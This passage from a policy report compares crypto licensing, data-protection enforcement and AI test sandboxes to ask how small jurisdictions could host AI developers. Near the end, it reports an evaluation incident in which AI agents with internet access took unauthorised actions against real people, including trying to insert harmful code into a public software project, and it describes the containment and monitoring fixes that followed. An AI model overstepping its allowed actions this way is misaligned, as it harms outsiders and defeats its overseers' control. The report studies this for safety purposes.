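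The commission then had to secure the remaining crypto. On 12 November a judge authorised it to move the assets into its own digital wallets, but it needed Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang to make the transfers because they held the codes (Hartnell, in *FTX US chief 'in contempt' over Bahamian court order*). It had named both men in its letter to the police three days earlier. Cayman Compass reported that the commission valued the assets at $3.5 billion. FTX's new American managers valued them at less than $300 million, because most were FTT tokens that hardly anyone would buy by then.

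FTX had also let Bahamian customers withdraw money while others couldn't, and said local regulators required it. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas denied requiring it in *Securities Commission Addresses FTX Statement on Bahamian Withdrawals* (2022), and warned that such payments might be reversible in the insolvency.

Attorney General Pinder defended the commission in his *National Address on Behalf of The Government of The Bahamas* (2022), saying that it was the first regulator in the world to take significant steps against the group and that no other jurisdiction "could have moved this quickly". He pointed out that many countries had no crypto law and that The Bahamas had never regulated Alameda. In its *Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas added that later hacking attempts had justified taking the assets.

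This is a good defence of the commission's conduct in the final week. The Bahamas acted within eight days of the first press report, while Alderney took more than ten weeks to suspend Full Tilt after the American charges. But the defence hardly addresses the previous fourteen months, when the commission could have checked where customers' money was going. The commission later claimed $221.55 million in penalties from the failed subsidiary, but agreed to let customers and other creditors be paid first, according to the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Supreme Court Sanctions Agreement for FTX DM Joint Official Liquidators* (2025).

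Bank supervisors faced the same problem in 1991, when the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed after years of fraud. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, a major subsidiary was in the Cayman Islands and its managers were in London, and no authority oversaw the whole group. The following year the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from large economies, recommended that a single capable home authority supervise each international bank as a whole. Other countries could turn away a bank that lacked such a supervisor. An AI developer could create a similar gap in supervision by licensing a subsidiary on an island while its models, engineers and safety records stayed with a parent in California.

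### Malta's few licences and Estonia's many

In 2018 Malta passed three laws to make itself the "Blockchain Island", named after the shared digital ledger behind most cryptocurrencies. Binance, soon the world's largest crypto exchange, announced that it was moving there, and the prime minister publicly welcomed it. But the rules were demanding, and applicants needed a licensed agent to vouch for them. Dozens of companies operating under temporary permission never applied. In 2020 Malta's financial regulator said it had not authorised Binance. The country issued its first full licences in 2021, and only about a dozen companies held one by the end of 2024.

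Estonia began licensing crypto companies at about the same time, with only basic background checks, and attracted well over a thousand. By one unofficial estimate, more than half of the world's crypto companies were once Estonian. A finance ministry official said many of them had "minimal" connections to the country and that their customers were in distant places (Akhtar, 2020, *Estonia has withdrawn licenses from over 1000 crypto companies this year*). Estonia's anti-money-laundering agency, the Financial Intelligence Unit, had to supervise them all.

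The 2020 withdrawals left about 400 licences. A stricter law took effect in March 2022, and another 389 authorisations then ended, about half of them because the companies gave them up. Fintech Baltic's *100 Active Authorisations in Estonia for Providing Virtual Asset Services* reported that 100 remained on 1 May 2023. These counts are slightly inconsistent, since the Estonian agency had counted only 381 valid authorisations at the end of 2021, but the number clearly fell. Only 135 renewal applications arrived by the June 2022 deadline, and the law firm Sorainen counted four new licences under the stricter law.

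Much of the harm was done abroad. Foreign authorities' inquiries to the agency in 2021 concerned €1.33 billion, half of which had only passed through Estonia, and the most common suspected crime was fraud committed in other countries (Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (2022)). One licensee, Garantex, moved money linked to crime, according to the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit's *Garantex Europe OÜ lost right to provide virtual currency services*. Garantex lost its licence in February 2022 but kept operating, mainly from Moscow, until American and European police seized its website in March 2025.

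The clean-up also missed Zondacrypto, one of Poland's best-known exchanges. The company, then called BitBay, left Poland for Malta in 2018 and later moved to Estonia. The Estonian agency partly suspended its licence in May 2026 and revoked it on 29 June (Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit, *The Financial Intelligence Unit revokes the operating licence*, 2026). By then the company owed at least €431.9 million and had about €167,000 in known assets (Rzeczpospolita, *Zondacrypto była winna dłużnikom ponad 400 mln euro*, 2026).

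Zondacrypto's bankruptcy trustee thinks the company may have been permanently insolvent by the end of 2022, yet it took customers' deposits for three more years (Money.pl, *432 mln euro długu. Ujawniamy, co estoński sąd znalazł w Zondacrypto*, 2026). Polish prosecutors have told customers to send their claims to the trustee in Estonia, because joining the criminal case in Poland isn't enough (Money.pl, *Decyzja sądu ws. Zondacrypto. Prokuratura kieruje klientów z roszczeniami*, 2026).

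Cutting licences from over a thousand to a hundred should have given the Estonian agency more time for each company. But an agency that mainly looks for money laundering may never check whether an exchange can repay its customers. AI supervision could have a similar gap if a small jurisdiction assigned it to privacy or company registry staff, who might check data handling carefully but never test what a model can do.

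### Hosts that turned companies away

Bermuda and Gibraltar started at about the same time as Malta and Estonia but licensed companies more selectively. Bermuda's 2018 law led to staged licences. A new company can start with a small test, move to a temporary licence with conditions and later apply for a full one. Gibraltar's rules took effect in January 2018 and set broad principles, such as holding enough capital and protecting customers' assets, which the regulator applies to each business.

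This gives a small authority time to learn about a company before it grows, but the company can still fail. The crypto lender BlockFi, whose international arm had a Bermudian licence, went bankrupt later in November 2022, partly because it had lent hundreds of millions of dollars to Alameda. A regulator in Bermuda could hardly have judged that loan without knowing what was happening inside FTX.

Singapore, which has about 6 million people and a much larger financial regulator, was stricter still. By the end of 2021, more than 100 of its roughly 170 applicants for crypto licences had withdrawn or been refused. But its law let a company run its business from Singapore without a crypto licence if it served only customers abroad, and Singapore's reputation still suffered if such a company failed. In 2022 the crypto company Terraform Labs and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital collapsed. Both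 had close links to Singapore, and neither had a crypto licence there.

Since 30 June 2025, companies in Singapore that provide crypto services only to foreign customers have needed a licence from the Monetary Authority of Singapore. The authority said it would "generally not issue" one, because such businesses carry a high risk of money laundering and it can't supervise them effectively when most of their regulated activity happens elsewhere. Operating without a licence can bring a fine of up to S$250,000 and three years in prison.

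Many other small hosts seek out businesses whose customers all live abroad. Singapore can refuse them because the reputation of its large banking industry is worth more than crypto fees. Some exchanges reportedly planned to move staff to Dubai or Hong Kong, so the rule may have protected Singapore better than it protected the exchanges' customers. A host that applied the same rule to AI would refuse to license a company that sells risky services only to foreigners, however much it paid.

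### One licence for the whole EU

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to exchanges and similar companies since 30 December 2024. Companies that were already operating legally had until mid-2026 at the latest to get a new licence. The regulation uses mutual recognition, so a licence from one member state serves as a "passport" to operate in the others.

A crypto exchange applies to one national authority for a licence, and the authority normally has 40 working days to decide once the application is complete. After approval, the exchange tells that authority which other member states it wants to serve. The authority passes this on, and the exchange has to wait at most 15 days after giving notice before it can start there. France can't demand a second licence from a company that Malta has approved. If French officials suspect a breach, they must first notify the Maltese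 authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and can act themselves only if Malta's response is inadequate.

About one in 800 EU residents lives in Malta. If a Maltese-licensed exchange failed and its customers lost €1 billion, spread evenly across the EU's population, people in Malta would lose about €1.3 million. Malta would still keep the fees, jobs and taxes from the other exchanges it had attracted.

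Malta approved several large exchanges within weeks of MiCA's start date. Its regulator, the MFSA, could move quickly partly because its 2018 rules resembled MiCA (MFSA, 2025). In April 2025, ESMA decided to review how Malta had authorised one unnamed company. Its July report found that Malta fully met expectations on staff and resources, largely met them on supervision and only partially met them on the authorisation itself (BusinessNow.mt). Several material issues were unresolved when Malta granted the licence.

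The Maltese authority welcomed the report and stressed its overall verdict that the authority was "largely meeting expectations". ESMA examined only one licence, so its finding can't show that Malta is generally careless. ESMA thought the regulator had enough experts, yet the regulator still approved the company too early. Hiring more staff wouldn't fix that if the regulator was hurrying to win business from other member states. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025) notes that ESMA also advised every national authority that was licensing crypto companies.

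In September 2025 the market regulators of France, Italy and Austria said that national authorities were applying MiCA too differently, and asked for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly. The head of the French regulator said it might refuse to honour some licences issued in other member states, although she recognised that this would be legally difficult and bad for the single market. Malta, already in conflict with Austria over its gambling law, replied that central supervision would add bureaucracy.

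Zondacrypto is an example of what the critics fear. It applied for a MiCA licence in Cyprus while insolvent. Poland's financial regulator and internal security agency used information from prosecutors to stop it at the last moment, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zondacrypto była o włos od przetrwania* (2026). With that licence, the exchange could have kept taking Polish customers' money under EU passporting rules. Polish officials stopped it because they happened to know about the company, and a Portuguese authority without that information would have had little reason to intervene.

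The European Commission proposed central supervision in December 2025. The European Central Bank wants ESMA to authorise every crypto provider in the Union and to have the power to punish them (Maldonado (2026), *El BCE quiere que la ESMA supervise el cripto europeo bajo MiCA*). In December 2026, the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a narrower version, in which ESMA would supervise only the "significant" providers (The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026)). National authorities would keep some duties while ESMA builds up its staff. Parliament still has to negotiate the law with the member states' governments, so for now Malta and Cyprus can keep issuing licences that are valid across the Union.

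### Ireland and the technology companies

Ireland is the closest parallel to a small state that supervises AI developers. It has about 5.4 million people, and a few American multinationals pay a large share of its corporate tax. Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters there. So does OpenAI, which made its Irish company responsible for European users' data in February 2024.

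Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. If an Austrian complains about Facebook, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, as the *lead authority*, investigates and writes a draft decision. The other countries' authorities have four weeks to object. If Ireland rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote, and Ireland has to follow the result.

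The Board has forced Ireland to be tougher in several large cases:

| Case | Ireland's draft fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach, 2020 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for personalised ads, 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of Facebook data to the United States, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

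noyb, the organisation of the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, filed the Facebook complaint on the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland accepted Facebook's argument that its contract with users allowed the personalised ads, but the Board rejected that argument. Ireland announced its final decision more than four and a half years after the complaint. Before that decision, in 2021, the European Parliament asked the Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the law properly.

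Ireland's authority answers that these cases were new and complicated, and that companies will get any fine overturned if investigators are not thorough. It has imposed larger total fines than any other European data protection authority, about €4 billion by the end of 2025. In the transfers case, it had ordered Meta to stop sending the data and thought also fining the company would be disproportionate. The authority has grown from about 30 people in 2014 to roughly 250.

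Yet it had collected only about €20 million of the €4 billion, because companies don't have to pay until an Irish court confirms the fine, and the biggest cases were under appeal. Ireland also sued the Board for telling it to open a new investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data, and the EU's General Court ruled against Ireland in January 2025. Later that year the Irish government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its three data protection commissioners. Other countries have to take Ireland's independence on trust, though none of this proves that it goes easy on its largest taxpayers.

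Norway, which has about as many people as Ireland, showed that a small authority can restrain a global firm when the law lets it act. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR. In July 2023 its data protection authority used an emergency procedure to ban Meta's personalised ads in Norway for three months, and then fined the company one million kroner, about $100,000, for each day it disobeyed. In October the Board told Ireland to extend the ban across Europe. Norway's authority had only a few dozen staff and knew far less about Meta's systems than Ireland's did, but Norway didn't host Meta's European headquarters.

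Ireland's data protection authority can also act quickly. In August 2024 it went to the High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to suspend the practice within days. The question was simple, and the authority didn't need to understand the model to ask a judge to stop X from using the data. Measuring whether Grok could help someone attack a power grid would have been much harder.

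OpenAI's move to Ireland also changed who can act against it. In 2023, Italy's regulator could order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT because the company had no European establishment and therefore no lead authority. Today the Italian regulator would normally have to go through its Irish counterpart or use the emergency procedure.

From April 2027, a new EU regulation will set deadlines for cross-border data protection cases, generally 15 months with a possible extension for difficult ones. That should reduce delays, though it leaves the same authority in charge.

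### The AI Office

Under the AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the duties of general-purpose model developers, through its AI Office in Brussels. There is no lead national authority, so a developer can't get a more lenient supervisor for its models by basing itself in Dublin or Valletta. National authorities still supervise many of the products that other companies build on those models, and the GDPR authorities remain responsible for data protection.

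The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or hire outside experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to dangers it has missed. The Bahamian commission could also demand information about FTX Digital Markets' operations, according to Rolle's affidavit (quoted by Hartnell), but it didn't regulate Alameda.

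The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some work on model safety. The others include lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI. It has set aside about €9 million for outside help with testing. A frontier developer can spend more than that on a few leading researchers. The EU therefore depends a good deal on what developers choose to tell it, as a small host would.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most leading American developers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. There was no public record of a fine by early December 2026, which isn't surprising because the Commission had held its enforcement power for only four months.

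The Commission took over supervision of large online platforms under a separate law, partly because of frustration with Ireland. It opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, €120 million, two years later. Cases against AI developers might take as long. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so the AI Office would then be ruling on a model that few people still used.

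## Do test sites produce knowledge that others can use?

A regulator that can't assess a company's products from documents may learn more by watching the company test them. Many governments now run test programmes for AI, and supporters expect the results to help other countries. Whether they do depends on what a programme measures, what it publishes and who uses the findings. Two older programmes, for self-driving cars in Arizona and delivery drones in Rwanda, had very different results.

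### Arizona and Uber

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the $150 testing permit that California required. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent its cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". The move was a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, although Arizona, with more than 7 million people, isn't a small jurisdiction.

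Arizona required very little of developers testing self-driving cars. Under a 2015 executive order, someone inside or outside the car had to be able to direct it if necessary, but developers didn't have to apply to anyone before they started.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software did not classify her correctly or predict that she would cross the road. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. According to the NTSB's summary, the safety driver had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per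 hour.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules. The company had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but it left its rules alone. When the board adopted its report in November 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had. The board compared Arizona with two other states:

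| State in 2019 | Tests with a safety driver | Tests with nobody in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No application | A written statement, which the state had no process for verifying |
| Pennsylvania | Voluntary permit, which all six developers had obtained | Not allowed |
| California | Compulsory permit; 62 approved | Separate, stricter permit; one approved |

Other governments did learn from the crash. Pennsylvania officials told the board that the crash had strongly influenced the guidance they issued in July 2018. Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh, and the state had no guidance for such tests before the crash. When Uber returned there in December 2018, it had a permit, two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. But the useful findings came from federal investigators, who had access to Uber's data and published what they found. Arizona's programme had not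 required Uber to report anything that another state could learn from.

A permit system doesn't guarantee useful knowledge. California made developers report each year how often their software or a safety driver ended automated driving. Suppose a cautious developer's car hands back control whenever either of two sensors fails, which happens 20 times in 10,000 miles. A rival lets its car continue on one sensor and reports five handovers over the same distance. The rival looks four times better, though its car may be more dangerous. The NTSB noted this criticism of the reports and said that no comprehensive study had tested whether stricter state rules made testing safer.

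Arizona gained an industry when Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Waymo's researchers later compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix and three other cities with estimates for human drivers, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Outsiders can check part of this work because federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021. Arizona helped by opening its roads to the cars, but most of the evidence came from Waymo and the federal government.

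### Rwanda and Zipline

Rwanda also attracted an American company whose test was hard to run at home. Zipline, a Californian drone maker, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016. American rules generally required a drone's pilot to keep it in sight, which ruled out flights to a hospital an hour's drive away. Rwanda's government, unlike Arizona's, was also the customer, so it had its own reasons to notice if the blood didn't arrive.

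In January 2018, after more than a year of flights, Rwanda announced *performance-based* rules for drones, which it had drafted with the World Economic Forum. These rules set the level of safety that a flight must reach, whereas a conventional rule might limit a drone's weight or ban it from flying out of sight. A company can propose its own way to reach that level, such as a parachute, a backup motor or a route that avoids villages. Hadfield and Clark's scheme for private AI regulators is based on the same idea.

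Nisingizwe and colleagues measured some of the benefits in a study of 12,733 orders for blood products between 2017 and 2019, published in *The Lancet Global Health* (2022). Drones took about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than estimated for road delivery. After a year, hospitals were throwing away 67% less expired blood. These results are good for patients, but they concern the delivery service rather than the rules. A foreign aviation regulator would also want to know how often the drones failed in flight and whether a stricter rule would have prevented the failures.

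Other governments took several things from Rwanda:

- **Ghana** brought in Zipline itself, which began delivering medical supplies there in April 2019.
- **Telangana**, an Indian state, tested medical drones in 2021 with help from the World Economic Forum, which had drawn on Rwanda's experience for a guide to drone regulation.
- **The United States** let Zipline carry medical supplies in North Carolina in 2020 and certified it as an air carrier in 2022. Zipline could point to its years of flights in Africa, but the American regulator still put it through its own process.

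The EU's 2019 drone rules also require many operators to assess the risk of a particular kind of flight. This does not show that Rwanda influenced them, because Europe's aviation agency had proposed that approach in 2015, before Zipline's first delivery in Rwanda.

The lessons from drone delivery were useful in other countries partly because the task hardly changes from one country to another. A drone that can carry blood over Rwandan hills can probably do it in Ghana, but an AI tool that screens loan applicants in Kigali might work badly in Accra, where people have different jobs, debts and credit records.

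### From application to exit

Most AI test programmes today follow the regulatory sandbox that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened to financial technology companies in 2016. They differ from both Arizona's open roads and Rwanda's contract with one company. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the sandbox idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines.

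Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, which draws on work by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, divides a sandbox into three phases. For example, a start-up might want to sell software for ranking job applicants under the EU's AI Act.

Before the test, the start-up applies and explains what is new about the product and where it needs the regulator's help. In the first year of its sandbox, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to testing. Accepted start-ups agree a test plan with the regulator. A start-up with hiring software might test it with three employers and 2,000 job applicants for six months, have a recruiter check every rejection, and stop if the software rejects older applicants much more often than the recruiters do.

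During the test, the regulator monitors the results and advises the start-up. If the start-up keeps to the plan and follows that advice in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaking the AI Act. It still has to compensate anyone the test harms, whereas El Salvador's research exemption removes much of that liability.

At the end of the test, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did and what both sides learned. The start-up can show the report to the bodies that later check its product, and they have to take it into account. But the report isn't an approval, and Ahern points out that the start-up leaves without any legal presumption that its product complies.

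The public sees the exit report only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, but a foreign regulator would learn much more from a detailed account of a test that failed.

### What the financial sandboxes showed

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance, and there isn't much of it. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche studied the British programme in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). The FCA admitted companies in cohorts, so the researchers could compare companies that had entered with similar ones that had not, before and after entry. Companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered, and their chance of raising any rose by about 50%, for example from 10% to 15% in a given quarter.

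The gains were larger for small and young companies, which investors usually know least about. This suggests that the sandbox worked partly as a signal that someone competent had looked at the business. The FCA chose promising applicants, and comparing cohorts corrects for some of the resulting bias. It can't rule out that companies applied just when they were about to raise money anyway.

The World Bank's 2020 review, *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes*, covered 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries. Ahern reports that policymakers gave the World Bank mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition. The review also found that sandboxes used a lot of staff time to help a few companies directly. An office that answers companies' questions about the rules can help far more of them, and sooner.

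Money raised by companies is not evidence of better rules. Suppose two countries each run a sandbox for lending apps. Officials in one notice that an app misleads poor borrowers about its fees and make the company stop. Officials in the other miss the same practice at a second company. The second company will earn more, at least for a while, and investors may prefer it. FTX raised hundreds of millions of dollars around the time it got its Bahamian licence. To judge a sandbox as a source of knowledge, a government would have to count other things, such as customers' complaints and losses, or rules that changed because of a test.

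### Singapore, Utah and Malta

The number of AI sandboxes has grown quickly. The Datasphere Initiative's 2026 survey, *AI sandboxes and the private sector*, counts 90 in 39 countries. National governments run most of them, but 11 are local and seven span several countries. The count shows how popular sandboxes are but doesn't measure what people have learned from them.

Singapore has published more usable material than most. In 2022 its government launched AI Verify, a set of software tests and checklists for AI systems, and a year later released the software for anyone to use. A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests language models and the products built on them. In early 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 companies that test it. Changi General Hospital, for example, worked with the technology company SoftServe on a tool that summarises medical reports.

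According to the resulting report, ready-made test questions seldom suited a particular product, so testers had to write their own. They often had to examine the steps inside a system as well as its final answer. Many used a second AI model to grade the first one's answers, which saved time but needed human checks. A hospital in Nairobi could apply these lessons without adopting any Singaporean law. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents.

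Singapore's programme doesn't relax rules, so it offers little to a developer that wants to escape them. Other governments have made some use of its material. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology worked with Singapore to map AI Verify onto the institute's own framework for managing AI risks, so a company can see which checks count towards both. There is less evidence on results, because the participants were volunteers and the pilot wasn't designed to show whether testing made their products safer than similar untested ones.

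A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to reduce penalties or waive certain state requirements for a company during a test. Agreements last up to twelve months and can be extended once. The first was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental-health app for teenagers. At about the same time, the office studied mental-health chatbots more widely. In 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires these chatbots to tell users they are not human and bars their suppliers from selling users' health information.

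Utah is a rare case in which a government's AI test office clearly contributed to a rule. But its work didn't settle how other states would regulate AI therapy. Illinois, which could have read that work, banned AI from providing therapy a few months later.

In January 2026 Utah announced a riskier trial, in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The trial covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes painkillers and other drugs that people often abuse. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acts alone. The state said it would track safety, cost and whether patients kept taking their medicine.

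The check on 250 renewals can catch common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. If the software makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, the doctors have a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250. If they find no errors, Utah can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. Utah could learn much more by comparing hospital visits among these patients with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions. Texas or Kenya could use the results if Utah published them, since the medicines are the same everywhere. Utah also has good reason to watch closely because the risk falls mainly on its own patients.

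Malta tried to certify technology rather than test it for a limited time. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, set up in 2018 as part of the "Blockchain Island" plan, offers voluntary certificates, at first for blockchain systems and later also for AI. An independent auditor checks the technology against the company's own technical description of how it works. The company must also keep records that investigators can examine later and name someone who can step in if the system causes harm.

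A certificate that a system matches its description could help a buyer who can't inspect the software. But a system that matches a bad description can still treat people unfairly. There is little public sign that regulators in larger countries rely on the certificates. The authority added a sandbox in which start-ups can work towards certification in stages, which suggests that the full audit was too much for many of them.

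### The EU's national sandboxes

Every EU country must set up at least one AI sandbox or join one with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and many governments were going to miss it. In a 2025 count that Marcelin cites, Ahern found that only Spain had a sandbox running, while 16 of the 27 countries had not announced any plans. The EU has since amended the AI Act to move the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

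Spain's test site has produced the most useful knowledge so far. It admitted 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025, and that December Spain's AI agency published guidelines for complying with the EU AI Act, based on its early work with the companies behind those systems. The guidelines can directly help start-ups in Portugal or Malta, which have to follow the same Act. Few other test sites can help companies abroad this directly, because most operate under laws that no other country shares.

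Companies can also shop around, because 27 sets of officials apply the same law. Irish officials might tell the start-up with the recruitment software that it has to test for age bias in every occupation. Officials in another country might accept a single overall test under the same article. The start-up could choose the second country and then sell its software across the EU. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage". Marcelin adds that some authorities will have more money and staff than others, so they might differ in strictness even if none means to be lenient.

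AI companies gain less from shopping around than crypto companies did, because a sandbox doesn't grant an EU-wide licence. It can't suspend the AI Act's requirements, and authorities can still find that a product breaks the law after the sandbox issues its exit report. A company can instead get a legal presumption of compliance by following harmonised European standards, although EPRS reports that only one of these for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026. Ahern worries that companies will see too little benefit in the sandboxes to apply at all. Careful companies could stay away while a few weaker ones look for the most lenient authority.

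The EU is trying to make the sandboxes more alike. The AI Office can now run one for the whole Union, according to the European Parliament's summary of the amendments. On 9 September 2026, the Commission also proposed common principles for sandboxes in general. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) sees this as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below. The principles would not be binding, and they are meant for fields that EU legislation doesn't yet cover, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. They may therefore do little for AI sandboxes.

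Outside the EU, test results are even harder to use in another country. The Datasphere Initiative found that it is often hard to bring products tested in a sandbox into real use, particularly in countries with different rules. It recommends that governments recognise one another's sandboxes, or at least agree on how to evaluate products, and that they publish their testing methods. Publishing methods is easier, since a government can do it alone and without revealing a company's secrets.

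### From applications to frontier models

Nearly all of these programmes test applications. Utah is testing whether a particular tool renews prescriptions safely, and Spain is testing whether a particular product meets the AI Act. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities means finding out how much harm a malicious user could do with it. That usually requires switching off safeguards and giving the model tools that an attacker would have.

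The results are also harder to share. Utah can publish every error its prescription software makes, but a laboratory that discovers how to get a model to help with a biological weapon can't publish the method. Other governments therefore have to trust the laboratory's summary or repeat the work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, has the most experience of such tests outside the developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and that non-profit groups around the world use its testing software. AISI's record is good evidence that a government test site can produce knowledge others use. It is no evidence that a site has to offer developers looser rules in exchange, because Britain doesn't offer them.

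AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one of the institute's own tests, in July 2026, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. It had given them internet access and, with the developers' agreement, turned off some of the filters that normally block misuse. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

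The institute found no resulting harm in the outside world, but said that several cases had come close to causing it. Staff had deliberately left the connection open, so the agents had not escaped from the test environment. The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alert revealed it three days later. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

The test's location did not protect outsiders. The software maintainer could have lived in any country, and would have been just as exposed if the computers had been in San Salvador or Douglas. In October, AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected".

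### What a small host would need

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. That is about £1 per person in Britain, but the same budget would be nearly £780 per resident of the Isle of Man. A small host could run a narrower programme with perhaps a dozen people, but some costs don't shrink with the programme. Keeping two people watching a test day and night takes about ten employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The host also needs specialists who can tell whether an answer about viruses or power grids is dangerous, and developers pay such people far more than a small government can.

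Even AISI needed outside help after the incident. It paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months while several of its teams worked on security with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Few small jurisdictions have a comparable agency that could help them.

**Access to models.** Testers need a model before its release, with enough time to study it and at least some safeguards off. AISI has no legal power to demand this and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Britain can offer developers a large market, respected experts and close ties to American intelligence agencies. A small host could make access a condition of a licence, but a developer that disliked the condition could do without the licence. For an American model, the host would also need Washington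 not to object, and the order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that Washington can object suddenly.

A host that tests a model over the internet has to trust the developer to provide the right version. If it gets a copy of the weights instead, it has to protect them from foreign spies. Testing over the internet is much safer for a government whose police force has only a handful of computer specialists.

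The changes AISI made after the incident are a reasonable minimum for isolating tests. It now has to justify giving a model internet access, and it limits which parts the model can reach. Its monitoring can flag or block a forbidden action as it happens. It also checks beforehand that the task is solvable, because faulty instructions had led some agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. A small host would have to build copies of the websites and software that a test requires, so that agents don't touch the real ones. It should also know whom to call abroad. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn the people they had contacted.

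A host without these resources could still contribute by joining larger institutes' work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network of government AI testers has ten members, including Singapore and Kenya, and completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. In an earlier joint exercise, members tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu. Such a test depends on native speakers who can judge the answers, and the model doesn't need internet access.

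## Can other states contain a permissive host?

Other countries can't repeal El Salvador's Article 19, but they can penalize a host for a lax law by withholding something it or its companies need. They have done this for decades to shipping registers, banks, airlines and tax havens. Each system relies on a *chokepoint*, a place or company that an activity has to pass through and that other states control. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses the systems for shipping, aviation and money laundering as models for one that would cover frontier AI.

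| System | Chokepoint | What outsiders check | What the host or its companies can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port-state control | Port | Individual ships | Days in detention, then entry to ports |
| Financial grey lists | Correspondent bank | Laws against money laundering and how well they work | Quick, cheap foreign payments |
| Aviation audits | Airport | The country's aviation regulator | New routes, or all flights |
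| Minimum corporate tax | Parent company | Tax paid in each country | The tax, which another government collects |

### Ships in port

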